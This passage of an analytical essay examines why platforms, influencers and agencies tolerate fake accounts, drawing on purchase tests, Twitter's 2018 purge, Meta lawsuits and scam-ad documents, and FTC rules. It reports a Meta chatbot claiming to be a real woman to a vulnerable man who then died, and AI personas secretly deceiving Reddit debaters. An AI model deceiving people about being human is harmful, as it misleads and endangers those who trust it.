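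Huang and Liu's two-round model suggests that pooling, in which a low-quality influencer imitates a better one, becomes less common over time. They assume that some consumers learn the influencer's quality in the first round, so a larger share are informed in the second. However, new, uninformed consumers keep arriving, and a low-quality influencer who continues to imitate a better one has to buy more fakes than before.

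### A perfect list

Suppose a company has a perfect list of its fake accounts, and nobody else knows the list exists. If the company published the list or deleted the accounts, its reported users would fall by a tenth.

If a platform had a perfect list of its fake accounts, it could no longer justify keeping them by saying that it might delete real users by mistake. Deleting them would also cost almost nothing. The remaining reasons to keep them would be the user count itself and how people would react if it fell.

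The hypothetical platform has 100 million daily users and earns $15 million a day. If its 10 million fake accounts see as many advertisements as everyone else, they account for $1.5 million of that, or about $550 million a year. If advertisers already knew about the fakes, they would raise their bids as soon as the accounts were removed, from half a cent per impression to about 0.56 cents, and revenue would stay at $15 million a day. If advertisers had not known, they would have been overpaying. Announcing the removal would then invite demands for refunds, and bids might not rise enough to replace the revenue from the lost impressions.

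Investors might react calmly to a purge of fake accounts if they expected it. In Quartz's *Ending fake news means changing how Wall Street values Facebook and Twitter* (2017), the analyst Pachter said that everyone knew some followers were fake, that share prices should survive a purge if the companies kept growing, and that a cleaner platform might reassure advertisers. But a purge could do a great deal of damage if it showed that a company's earlier estimate was wrong. A company that had told investors that fewer than 5% of its users were fake, for example, would have to explain why the true figure was 10%.

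The profitable choice is probably to use the list privately. The company would stop showing advertisements to the fakes, ignore their votes when ranking posts, and delete the scammers and the worst spammers at once. It would then remove the rest gradually, so that new users covered the losses. A company growing at 19% a year, like Reddit, could hide the loss of a tenth of its users in about seven months. At the 3% a year that Meta reported for its daily users in June 2026, it would take about three and a half years. Advertisers would get better results in the meantime, but the public would still see inflated follower counts.

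The list also creates a risk for the company. Without it, managers can honestly report an estimate and warn that it might be wrong. Once it exists, repeating that estimate would mean reporting a number they know to be false, which could expose them to claims of fraud. A company that expects bad news may therefore prefer never to compile the list. Measuring poorly is cheaper than measuring well and staying silent, and it is much harder for outsiders to criticise.

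Several things would change the company's choice. If it expected an employee to leak the list, it would do better to publish it first and take credit. If a rival let an independent auditor in and advertisers moved their money, staying silent would lose the company more revenue every month. A rule requiring all platforms to publish on the same day would also help, because no company would look worse for being honest. Ron Berman, a marketing professor at Wharton, suggested changing the measure. If people judged an account by how many of its followers were valuable to them, platforms would have a reason to remove the fakes.

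Fines can work too, but only if they are large enough. If silence is worth $550 million a year to a company that sees a one-in-five chance of being caught that year, a fine has to exceed $2.75 billion to make honesty cheaper. Reuters's report *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) describes internal documents in which Meta made a similar comparison for scam advertisements, weighing the cost of stronger enforcement against penalties of up to $1 billion. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta calculated internally that revenue from scams would exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators.

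The documents also show that Meta limited how much business it would give up. Fortune (2025) reported that the company required 95% certainty before it banned a fraudulent advertiser, and that it would forgo at most 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million, to act against suspicious ads. Meta planned to cut its scam income from 10.1% of revenue in 2024 to under 6% by 2027, but according to TechSpot, it intended to concentrate on countries where regulators were about to act. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that one change had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

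These documents concern advertisers, who pay Meta directly. Fake accounts usually pay nothing, so a platform should be less tempted to tolerate them. But the case does show that a large platform can estimate what enforcement would cost and stop when the cost is too high, and that the threat of regulation affects where enforcement starts.

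## What purchase tests, purges and court records show about platforms' effort

Meta's documents on scam advertisements show the company deciding how much enforcement it could afford. But fake accounts could also persist simply because they are hard to find. If that were the only reason, all platforms should do about equally badly against similar fakes, and outside scrutiny should make little difference. If effort also matters, results should vary between companies, change when a company changes its priorities, and improve on the cases that outsiders point out.

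A difference between two companies is fairly weak evidence of effort, because sellers may supply better fakes for one platform than for another. The evidence is stronger when one company treats similar fakes differently in two places or in two years, or leaves alone accounts it has already identified as fake.

### Buying fakes to see who removes them

Most researchers who study fake accounts struggle to establish which accounts are fake. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues avoid this problem by buying engagement, because any account that delivers it is evidently being used for that purpose. The NATO centre has run this test since 2019. Between September and November 2025, the team registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then bought followers, likes, views, shares and comments from ten sellers and identified 30,011 accounts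 that delivered them. After four weeks they counted the engagement still online, and after five weeks they checked which accounts still existed.

| Platform | Accounts gone after five weeks | Engagement still online after four weeks | Engagement still online in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Not tested |
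| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83% or 68% | 100% |

The average removal rate was 50.4%, the highest in the series. This average gives each of the seven platforms equal weight, so it doesn't mean that half of the 30,011 accounts disappeared. The team compares it with 13% in 2024, but in their report on that earlier test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gave the average as 15%, which fits the figures for individual platforms better. They also checked the accounts in the 2024 test after four weeks instead of five.

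VKontakte, a Russian social network, accounts for nearly half of the improvement, because it went from removing 2% of the accounts to 96%. Fakes can't have become that much easier to spot in a year, so VKontakte probably changed something. The researchers note that the result would fit wider Russian efforts to tighten digital control, but their test can't establish the cause. VKontakte also left 70% of the engagement in place, including likes and comments from accounts it had deleted. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. Both platforms had already found the accounts they deleted, so leaving the engagement from those accounts in place was not a detection failure.

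The table shows two figures for TikTok because the 2025 report is inconsistent. The share of fake engagement still online is 83.13% in the report's text but 68.13% in its results table. The lower figure is probably a typo, because the text also describes TikTok and Instagram as weaker than Facebook and VKontakte, which fits only the higher figure. Either way, TikTok left most of the fake engagement online.

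The spending is also unclear. The report attributes €252 to the main test in one place and to a separate test with advertisements in another. The second fits better, because the two parts of the advertising test cost €130 and €121. The team also made ten payments to sellers totaling about $230, or roughly €200, which may be the cost of the main test. The report lists almost the same number of fake comments for both tests (17,553 and 17,442), so it may count some purchases twice. The whole experiment cost about €500 at most.

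A platform with strong defences can still have a low removal rate. Facebook suspended the team's automatically created accounts at once, so the fakes that sellers supply there have passed a strict sign-up check and may be unusually hard to detect. This explanation doesn't apply to TikTok, where the team's software could register accounts without solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups. Five weeks later, 96% of the TikTok fakes that delivered engagement were still there.

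Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, yet Facebook removed 39% of the accounts and Instagram 22%. The gap was much wider when the team used bought accounts to run advertisements and ordered fake comments on them. After three days, sellers had delivered less than 1% of the comments ordered on Facebook and 340% of those ordered on Instagram. Meta evidently knows how to keep fake comments off advertisements on one of its apps. The apps may use different systems, and the sellers may have had better accounts for Instagram, but the gap is hard to blame on detection being impossible.

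TikTok blocked every fake comment on the advertisements, although it removed few of the accounts in the main test. This could mean that TikTok protects its advertisers first, but the evidence is only suggestive because the samples were small and Instagram's result points the other way.

### What happened when somebody complained

TikTok was the only platform that answered the team's questions in 2025. The researchers sent it a sample of the manipulated posts, and it removed the fake engagement from those but did nothing about the rest. Part of the difference is that checking a post somebody has already identified is much easier than finding it among billions, but platforms also choose how much to spend on searching. TikTok told the researchers that its enforcement was improving every year and cited their results as evidence.

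User reports had less effect. Five weeks after the purchases, the team reported a sample of the fake accounts. Facebook removed almost a quarter of them within five days, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already deleted most of their fakes by then, so the accounts left to report were probably the hardest to detect.

The follow-up in the 2024 report is harder to excuse. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rechecked fake accounts that they had reported in 2022 and found that 82% to 95% of those on YouTube and TikTok were still active, compared with 54% to 67% on VKontakte, Facebook and Instagram and 11% on X. Platforms receive many mistaken and malicious reports and can't delete every account somebody complains about, but they had two years to review these.

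In 2024 the researchers suggested that most platforms had missed their purchases because the orders were small and detection systems respond only when several warning signs add up. They also pointed out that X had caught half of the accounts, so small-scale manipulation is detectable. X did even better on removal in 2025, but it published no report on its enforcement during that test, did not answer the team's questions, and got a slightly lower overall score than the year before.

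The tests measure only the cheap accounts that panels rent out, so they provide little evidence about carefully built personas with their own histories. Deleting accounts after five weeks may also be too late, because bought votes have most of their effect in the first hours. Sellers have at least become slower, delivering about 76.5% of the orders within three days in 2025, compared with about 96% in 2024.

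### Twitter's purge in 2018

An honest user count can hurt a platform's share price if investors treat the number of users as a measure of success. In July 2018, the Washington Post reported that Twitter had suspended more than 70 million accounts in May and June. On the next trading day, 9 July, Twitter's shares fell by as much as 9.8%, according to Fox Business' *Twitter stock falls as company tackles fake accounts*. They closed 5.4% lower, at $44.14, according to Samoa Observer's *Twitter's fake account purge drags stock lower*.

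Twitter's finance chief, Ned Segal, replied that most of the suspended accounts had been inactive for at least 30 days, so the company had not been counting them as users. If he was right, investors had mistaken the removed accounts for active fake ones. Even so, the share price had fallen, and any manager who owned shares would have noticed that a large removal figure could reduce their value.

Later that week Twitter removed "locked" accounts from its follower counts. It had locked them after a sudden change in behaviour, such as a burst of unwanted replies, and their owners had not confirmed that they were still in control. Real people had created most of them, according to Twitter's *Confidence in Follower Counts*, so the company did not regard them as ordinary bots. The change was expected to cut the combined follower count of all accounts by about 6%, according to WHYY's *Twitter is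 removing millions of fake followers from users' lists* (2018), although most people would lose four followers or fewer.

Twitter needed no new detector to remove these accounts from follower counts, because it had been locking such accounts for years while still displaying them as followers. Locked accounts could not post or see advertisements, and those locked for more than a month were already excluded from the user totals. Removing them therefore did not reduce the company's advertising slots or reported users, so it is hard to see why it took so long.

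The shares fell more sharply on 27 July, by as much as 20% in early trading, according to Fortune's *Twitter Shares Plunge as Company Predicts Decline in Users* (2018). Twitter (2018) had told shareholders that its monthly users fell by 1 million in the second quarter, to 335 million, and would probably fall by several million more in the third.

The 20% fall in Twitter's shares, often attributed to the removal of bots, came on the same day as a weak earnings forecast. Twitter expected third-quarter earnings, before interest, tax and similar items, of at most $235 million, while analysts had expected $268 million. The shares had also risen almost 80% since January, so they had further to fall. Twitter said that its clean-up of the platform, its refusal to pay phone companies for text-message services in some countries and, to a lesser extent, Europe's new privacy law had together reduced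 its monthly users by more than 3 million in the quarter. It did not say how much of that reduction came from the clean-up.

The clean-up doesn't seem to have put advertisers off. Twitter's advertising revenue rose 23% year on year to $601 million, and daily users rose 11%. Executives said on the earnings call that the clean-up had not hurt revenue, Malaysiakini reported. But Twitter had taken engineers off features meant to attract users and moved them to spam, abuse and the privacy law.

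The 2018 purge therefore supports the part of the incentive argument about market value much better than the part about advertising revenue. A company can lose market value by removing accounts, even ones it never counted, but there is no sign here that Twitter lost advertising money that fake accounts had brought in.

### Twitch's fake viewers

Twitch's 2025 action against fake viewers is harder to interpret. Streamers can buy "viewbots", software that opens many connections to a channel to make its live audience look larger. A bigger audience usually puts a channel higher in Twitch's listings, where real viewers choose what to watch. In late July 2025 the chief executive, Dan Clancy, announced that Twitch was improving its detection of viewbots, and in late August many channels showed smaller audiences.

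Outside trackers also recorded less viewing across the site, but viewing changes with school holidays and new game releases, so their data couldn't show how much of the fall was due to bots. Outsiders also can't tell what the action cost, because Amazon owns Twitch and doesn't publish its revenue separately. This also spared Twitch the kind of share-price scare that Twitter had. The episode shows that a company can decide to act on inflated counts that its own ranking rewards, but not how much earlier Twitch could have acted.

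### Peiter Zatko's complaint

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security from late 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. He filed a complaint with American regulators and the Justice Department that July, and it became public in August, while Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying the company. Most of it concerned poor security, but it also alleged that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing daily users and had no comparable reward for reducing spam.

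Zatko objected that Twitter's "less than 5%" figure for bots covered only the accounts the company counted as able to see advertisements, while users also ran into many bots outside that total. He did not call the figure a simple lie. He said that when he asked the person in charge of fighting manipulation how many spam bots there were altogether, he was told the company didn't really know. According to the complaint, senior managers had little wish to find out.

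Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. He repeated his main allegations under oath to a Senate committee in September 2022. Musk added them to his case against Twitter, but then bought the company in October, so no court ruled on them.

A dismissed executive has reasons to be harsh about his former employer, and the complaint gave no estimate of its own for the share of fakes. But if the bonuses were as he described, they are good evidence about motive, because they would have rewarded managers for a number that a stricter count would reduce. They would also help explain why a company might prefer not to compile a perfect list of its fakes.

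### The advertisers' case against Meta

The lawsuit over Potential Reach, Meta's estimate of how many people an advertisement could reach, has made more of a company's internal discussion public than either of these cases. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the two sides agree that Meta showed the estimate to every advertiser who used its main purchasing tool. They also agree that Meta always presented it as a number of people, although the software behind it always counted accounts.

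Accounts outnumber people because of second profiles, fakes, and profiles for businesses and clubs. Meta tried to reduce the gap during the period covered by the lawsuit. It worked to remove fake and duplicate accounts, and it limited the estimate to accounts that had been shown an advertisement in the previous 30 days.

The advertisers' trial brief quotes Meta's internal messages. Alex Schultz, who later explained Facebook's fake-account figures to the public, had acknowledged that fake and duplicate accounts made up more than 10% of the company's "people" number. When employees proposed a model that would reduce the inflation, others objected to the "revenue impact" and won. The product manager for Potential Reach, Meta's estimate of an ad's possible audience, responded that this was "revenue we should have never made". Employees also suggested telling advertisers that the estimate counted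 accounts, but the chief revenue officer resisted because the "people-based narrative" was central to what Meta sold. According to Cohen Milstein, the advertisers' law firm, their source code expert said Meta had built filters that would have removed many fake and duplicate accounts from the estimate but never switched them on.

If the jury accepts these claims, difficulty of detection can't explain the inflated number, because Meta could have corrected part of it with existing tools or a sentence of explanation. But one side's lawyers chose the quotations for their brief, and the expert has not been cross-examined at trial.

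Meta's public estimates of fake and duplicate accounts for late 2022 add up to more than the 10% that Schultz mentioned, so the messages don't reveal a secret number of fakes either. Investors could read those estimates in the company's filings, but a shopkeeper buying an ad saw only a number of "people".

The size of the inflation is still disputed. The advertisers' statistics expert estimates it at about 50% on average worldwide and 35–50% in the United States, far above the 10% in Schultz's message. The lawyers say 11 million advertisers overpaid by billions of dollars in total.

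Meta argues that Potential Reach was only an estimate and that it disclosed this. It added a note in 2017 that the figures were not meant to match census data, and another in 2020 that they depended on how many accounts each person used. The appeal judges answered that neither note made clear that the estimate measured accounts. Meta relies mainly on testimony from the marketing professor Catherine Tucker for its claim that advertisers did not set their budgets by Potential Reach.

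The Ninth Circuit ruled, two to one, that the advertisers could sue together for damages, but it left a jury to decide whether Meta had committed fraud. Judge Danielle Forrest, who disagreed in part, thought that too many of the questions would have different answers for different advertisers. Meta made the same objection in its unsuccessful request for a Supreme Court hearing, *Petition for Certiorari* (2024). The two lead plaintiffs did differ widely in their spending. One spent $379, and the other, an online retailer called DZ Reserve, spent more than $1 million on 740 campaigns.

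The case has still not reached a jury. In 2026 Meta appealed a ruling that it had asked for arbitration too late. Its contract has required arbitration since May 2018, and it says that defending itself against the two lead plaintiffs did not waive its right to arbitrate with the other advertisers. The advertisers reply that Meta turned to arbitration only after failing to win in court. The appeal judges had not set a date when MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* reported on the filings. If Meta wins, most of the 11 million advertisers would have to bring their claims one by one, which few small advertisers could afford.

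### Meta's scam advertisements

The internal documents that Reuters obtained in 2025 are about advertisers rather than fake followers, but they are relevant to effort because they describe what Meta did after its systems had found something suspicious. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reporters' Pulitzer-winning articles on the documents.

Meta expected a tenth of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but he would not give it. Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had already flagged. Meta required 95% certainty to ban an advertiser, and it charged suspects below that threshold more in its ad auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids".

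The high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, and the higher price does discourage some fraud. According to Stone, scam reports fell after the price change. But Meta earned more from each suspicious advertisement it still sold. Its rules were also more lenient toward large customers. According to the documents, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

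Meta's Chinese business offers something close to an experiment on whether a platform's effort matters. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home, but Chinese companies can use them to advertise to foreigners, and they spent more than $18 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. After Meta set up a special team, the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

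Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese agencies in again. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. According to the documents, the team paused its work after a change of strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck", the chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Stone replied that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

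The share of banned advertisements fell from 19% to 9% when Meta tried harder and rose again soon after it stopped, as the effort explanation predicts. At 2024 sales, that drop was worth about $1.8 billion a year. Other factors, such as scammers learning to avoid the new checks, may have contributed to the rebound, and the percentages are Meta's own rough estimates. But in May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had generated $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of them, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

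One of the documents describes scam messages, which are a closer parallel to fake accounts than the advertisements are because Meta earned nothing directly from them. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, a figure its staff hoped to reduce to 75%. Scammers often use fake or stolen profiles, so users who report them have already detected these accounts for the company. The cost of handling reports, at a time when Meta was also cutting staff, is a more likely explanation for its inaction than profit from the scammers.

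Stone said the documents gave a selective picture. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements so far in 2025. After the first article appeared, two US senators urged federal regulators to investigate. According to the documents, the Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating Meta over advertisements for financial scams.

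### European enforcement

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as manipulation by fake accounts, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X. It found that X's blue tick misled users, because anyone could buy the "verified" mark without X properly checking who they were. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Musk rejected the decision.

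The Commission did not rule on how well X removes bots. Its wider investigation, opened in December 2023, also covered X's measures against manipulation, but that part was still unresolved when it announced the fine. The decision therefore gives little direct evidence of X's effort against fakes, and X had one of the best removal rates in the NATO centre's test. The findings on advertising and research matter because they concern the records that outsiders would need to check X's claims.

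Other cases had gone less far by then. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had both made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. Meta denied breaking the law, and TikTok said that the demands for access could conflict with European privacy rules. The Commission had also opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential election over suspected interference, to examine whether the company did enough to limit coordinated fake activity around a vote. Neither an opened case nor a preliminary view is a finding against a company, which can still answer the accusation.

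### Platforms' own AI accounts

Some platforms have also added automated accounts of their own. In 2023 Meta gave AI characters their own profiles on Facebook and Instagram, but it soon abandoned most of them. At the end of 2024 Meta executive Connor Hayes told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do, with biographies and profile pictures, and to create and share content. Users then discovered some of the old profiles, including one for "Liv", described as a Black, queer mother of two. Meta deleted them within days, saying that they came from the early experiment and that a bug had stopped people from blocking them.

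These profiles were social bots, but they were not hidden, because each carried a label disclosing that Meta managed it. Another example is X's Grok, a chatbot with its own account that replies publicly when a user mentions it. Anyone can see that Grok is a chatbot, so automation alone does not make its replies astroturfing.

A label doesn't always prevent deception. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", whose conversation with a cognitively impaired man in New Jersey carried a notice that the messages came from AI. The chatbot still repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address where they could meet. He fell on his way there and later died.

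Such characters are evidence that Meta believes people will spend time with accounts that have no person behind them, and extra time gives it more room for advertisements. A company can believe this and still want to remove strangers' bots, which bring spam and scams and which it does not control, so the characters don't prove that platforms want bots, as critics sometimes claim. But once a platform's own characters can post and comment, the platform has to decide whether to count their activity in the totals it reports, and a reader who sees 200 comments under a post can't tell from the number how many of them people wrote.

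## Who else gains from inflated counts

Influencers and their agencies, like the platforms, would lose money if counts were accurate. An influencer with fewer followers usually earns less for a sponsored post, and an agency that takes a share of the fee earns less too. Someone who grows accounts to sell posts on them needs the numbers to look good until a sponsor pays.

### Creators who buy followers

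The American company Devumi sold fake followers, subscribers, views and likes on Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and other platforms. In October 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company and its owner, German Calas. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019), Devumi filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers, 32,000 for YouTube views, 4,000 for YouTube subscribers and 800 for LinkedIn followers. These are numbers of orders, so the number of fake followers was probably far larger.

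Actors, athletes, musicians and writers bought Twitter followers, and so did law firm partners and investment professionals who wanted to impress potential clients. Banks, recruiters and consultancies bought LinkedIn followers, as did marketing, advertising and public relations firms, whose own clients might expect them to spot a fake audience.

Buying followers can pay for itself quickly. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Announces Settlement Over Fake Followers* explains that companies often base an influencer's pay on her follower count. If a brand pays one cent per follower for a post, a creator who buys 10,000 followers at half a cent each spends $50 and earns an extra $100 from the first post.

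Calas received $2.5 million from Devumi or its parent company between 2014 and 2018. The FTC settled for a judgment of the same amount, but agreed to suspend the rest once he paid $250,000, provided he had told the truth about his finances. The settlement also banned him from selling social media influence. The FTC did not sue Devumi's customers, although it said the fake LinkedIn followers enabled buyers to deceive potential clients, investors, partners and employees.

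Besides making comparisons between rivals unfair, fake accounts can harm the people whose details they use. Paul, Weiss' *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019) cites reports that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, and that thousands of them used real people's personal details.

### The American rule on fake influence

An FTC rule in force since 21 October 2024 covers people who buy fake followers, views or similar signs of influence, as well as those who sell them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024), a buyer breaks the rule if she knew or should have known they were fake and they materially misrepresent her importance "for a commercial purpose". A seller breaks it if customers could use them to misrepresent themselves in this way.

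According to FTC staff guidance on the rule, a sign of influence is fake if it comes from a bot, an invented person, a hijacked account or an account that uses someone's details without consent. So is anything else that does not reflect a real person's activities or opinions, which might include likes that real people sell.

The rule leaves several parties without a reason or a right to act. A brand that hires an influencer with fake followers is not liable, which is reasonable because the brand is usually the victim. But an honest creator who lost the contract to that influencer cannot sue under the rule, because only the authorities can enforce it. A platform that merely displays an inflated count does not seem to be covered, since it neither buys nor supplies the followers.

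Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real*. To win a penalty, the FTC must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances clearly implied such knowledge, according to its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024). Showing that the buyer should have known the followers were fake is not enough.

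The FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes two cases that followed, against a fake home repair business and TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. Both cases relied on the rule's provisions about reviews, so neither tested its ban on fake followers.

The TruHeight case shows how a brand deals with detection. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company bought about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles, and a contractor used ChatGPT to write their comments. One founder told the contractor to use different internet addresses so that Facebook would not notice. In October 2023 he complained that almost 50 of the bots had been suspended in a week and that people were recognising them as bots.

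The contractor replied that 97 of the 176 accounts still worked and that only 15 of every 100 comments were flagged. Meta's platforms had therefore caught nearly half of the accounts, but the contractor had expected about that many losses and planned for them. When replacements are cheap, suspensions raise the cost of a campaign without necessarily stopping it.

The FTC treated the bots as deceptive under its general powers. It used the new rule only against fake reviews by employees and discounts for five-star reviews. The emails about the bots date from 2023, before the rule took effect. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the FTC required TruHeight and its founders to pay $750,000 because they could not afford the full amount.

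### Accounts built to win sponsors

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The company posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026).

Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that most of the accounts X removed were posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI. Their owners wanted to gain followers and then get paid promotion offers from AI companies. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026) also reports that some spammers used X's own chatbot, Grok, and that one operator had changed methods 40 times in six months.

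If a few people who read the replies follow such an account each day, its owner can eventually offer sponsors a large following that appears to care about AI. Sponsors see the follower count but may be paying to reach other bots. Bier did not say how many of the accounts had received money.

Bier also claimed that 99.99% of spam on X was economically motivated. If the remaining 0.01% were political, that would be about 28,000 of the 282.6 million accounts X suspended for manipulation in the year from October 2024. X took down over 13,000 accounts belonging to Iranian, Russian and Chinese networks shortly before the 2026 American midterm elections, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article critical of Reddit.

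The suspected Chinese network of 200,000 accounts is harder to classify, because TechRadar reported posts about data centres from only about 200 of them. If all 200,000 were political, Bier's figure would be too high, but commercial accounts would still make up more than 99% of the total. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and omit every campaign that X missed.

X shares revenue with creators, which gives some account owners a more direct reason to inflate engagement. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that the company was using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from the revenue-sharing programme.

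### Planted recommendations on Reddit

Some brands now write fake recommendations for chatbots to repeat. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini often cite Reddit because people regard its users as frank. OpenAI and Google both have agreements to use Reddit's content. A saucepan maker can post as a satisfied cook, buy votes and hope that a chatbot will recommend the pan.

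This could mislead more people than the original post does. A suspicious Reddit reader can check the account's history, but someone who asks a chatbot may learn only that Reddit users like the pan. Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents' worth of votes would lift a post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. But a post in that range may still not be mentioned, and the estimate does not show how many sales would follow.

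Brands faked recommendations long before chatbots could repeat them. When the FTC announced the Devumi settlement, it also described how the cosmetics company Sunday Riley posted fake reviews on the website of the beauty chain Sephora. The founder told employees to create three accounts each, give the company's products five stars and "dislike" negative reviews until Sephora removed them. "This directly translates into sales!!" she wrote. The announcement mentions no payment in the Sunday Riley settlement.

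An agency that plants posts by invented customers now takes a greater legal risk. FTC staff say agencies can be liable for writing or selling fake testimonials, and such a post would probably count as one. Reddit would not be liable merely for hosting the post, but it has a commercial reason to remove it.

### Why Reddit has more to lose

Reddit sells advertising and also licenses its users' posts. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million, according to its earnings release as cited by Novaknown. Advertising brought in $847 million of that, leaving $48 million from everything else. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to license Reddit's posts, or $15 million a quarter, which is less than 2% of Reddit's revenue.

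Both businesses depend on the claim that people write the posts. Because of the licences, fake posts harm Reddit more than they would a platform that only sold advertisements. Google is paying for the text itself, and planted recommendations make its chatbot's answers worse. Google is also large enough to complain or refuse to renew, unlike an advertiser who spends $379.

Reddit earns nothing directly from the sale of fake votes. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reported that Reddit's AI tools were removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day. If buyers had paid two cents for each, they would have spent about $40,000 a day, while Reddit's revenue was nearly $10 million a day. Protecting even a small part of that revenue would be worth more to Reddit than all those sales.

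The same tools reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. This is a better sign of progress than the number of votes removed because it measures what people saw, but without the starting level, it doesn't show how much spam remains.

Reddit has less incentive to act against a fake post when it is convincing. People may read it, reply to it and see the advertisements beside it, and Google may never learn that a brand wrote it. Novaknown argues that Reddit earns from real and fake posts alike. That is true of advertising in the short term, but Novaknown leaves out the damage to Reddit's reputation if readers or licence buyers find out about the fakes.

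A forum that wants human users may also be unable to recognise them. Novaknown describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly put AI personas on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum. Over about four months, the personas posted 1,783 comments under invented identities, including that of a rape victim. The people who argued with them reportedly did not notice they were AI. The volunteer moderators learned about the experiment only after the researchers had finished collecting data.

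Users of the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The 1,783 AI comments won 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. Novaknown gives success rates of 17% and 18% for two kinds of AI reply and about 3% for human ones, so the two AI rates must be based on a smaller total. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the experiment, and the company sent the researchers legal demands, but too late to protect users from the deception.

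### Agencies, measurement firms and politicians

An advertising agency can gain from fake followers without buying any. Suppose a shampoo maker pays an influencer $2,000 to reach 200,000 followers, of whom 60,000 are fake, and its agency takes 15% of the spending. The shampoo maker wastes $600, and the agency earns $90 on that $600. If the agency checked for fake followers and reported them, it would lose the $90 and might damage its relationship with the influencer.

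A good agency may accept that loss to keep its client's trust. But the client may never notice the problem, because a campaign can disappoint for many other reasons. Fernandez, who runs a marketing agency, advises companies to ask how their freelancers produce replies before celebrating the number. His advice also applies to firms that measure audiences. Checking who is behind public counts costs more than adding them up and produces less flattering figures, so a measurement firm has a reason to do it only if its customers will pay for accuracy.

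Politicians gain the appearance of popular support. The FTC's rule covers only commercial uses, so it probably does not stop a candidate from buying followers to win votes, though it might apply if she used the same followers to sell a book. The seller could be liable in either case, because other customers could use the same followers commercially.

A large fake following does not prove that a politician bought it, because anyone can order followers for somebody else's account, and fake accounts may follow famous people to look ordinary. Still, legislators who demanded a purge of fake accounts could see their own counts fall. There is no good evidence that this has influenced any law. Politicians also have a reason to want bots removed, as the suspected fake replies attacking both candidates in Georgia show.

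### Companies that sell detection

Detection companies gain when people think the problem is large. On the blog of Circleboom, which sells tools for managing X accounts, Akdogan (2026) writes in *Why do bots keep following me on X?* that a follower count that rises while replies stay flat is a sign of a "bot wave". The same pattern could equally mean that more people are reading without replying.

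Circleboom scores followers on their activity, account age, profile completeness, engagement and ratio of following to followers. These signals can catch crude fakes, but they could also flag a newcomer who follows forty football players and never posts, just as Botometer flagged people who had tweeted only once. A customer who removes such followers will see a long list of deleted "bots" and may conclude that the tool works.

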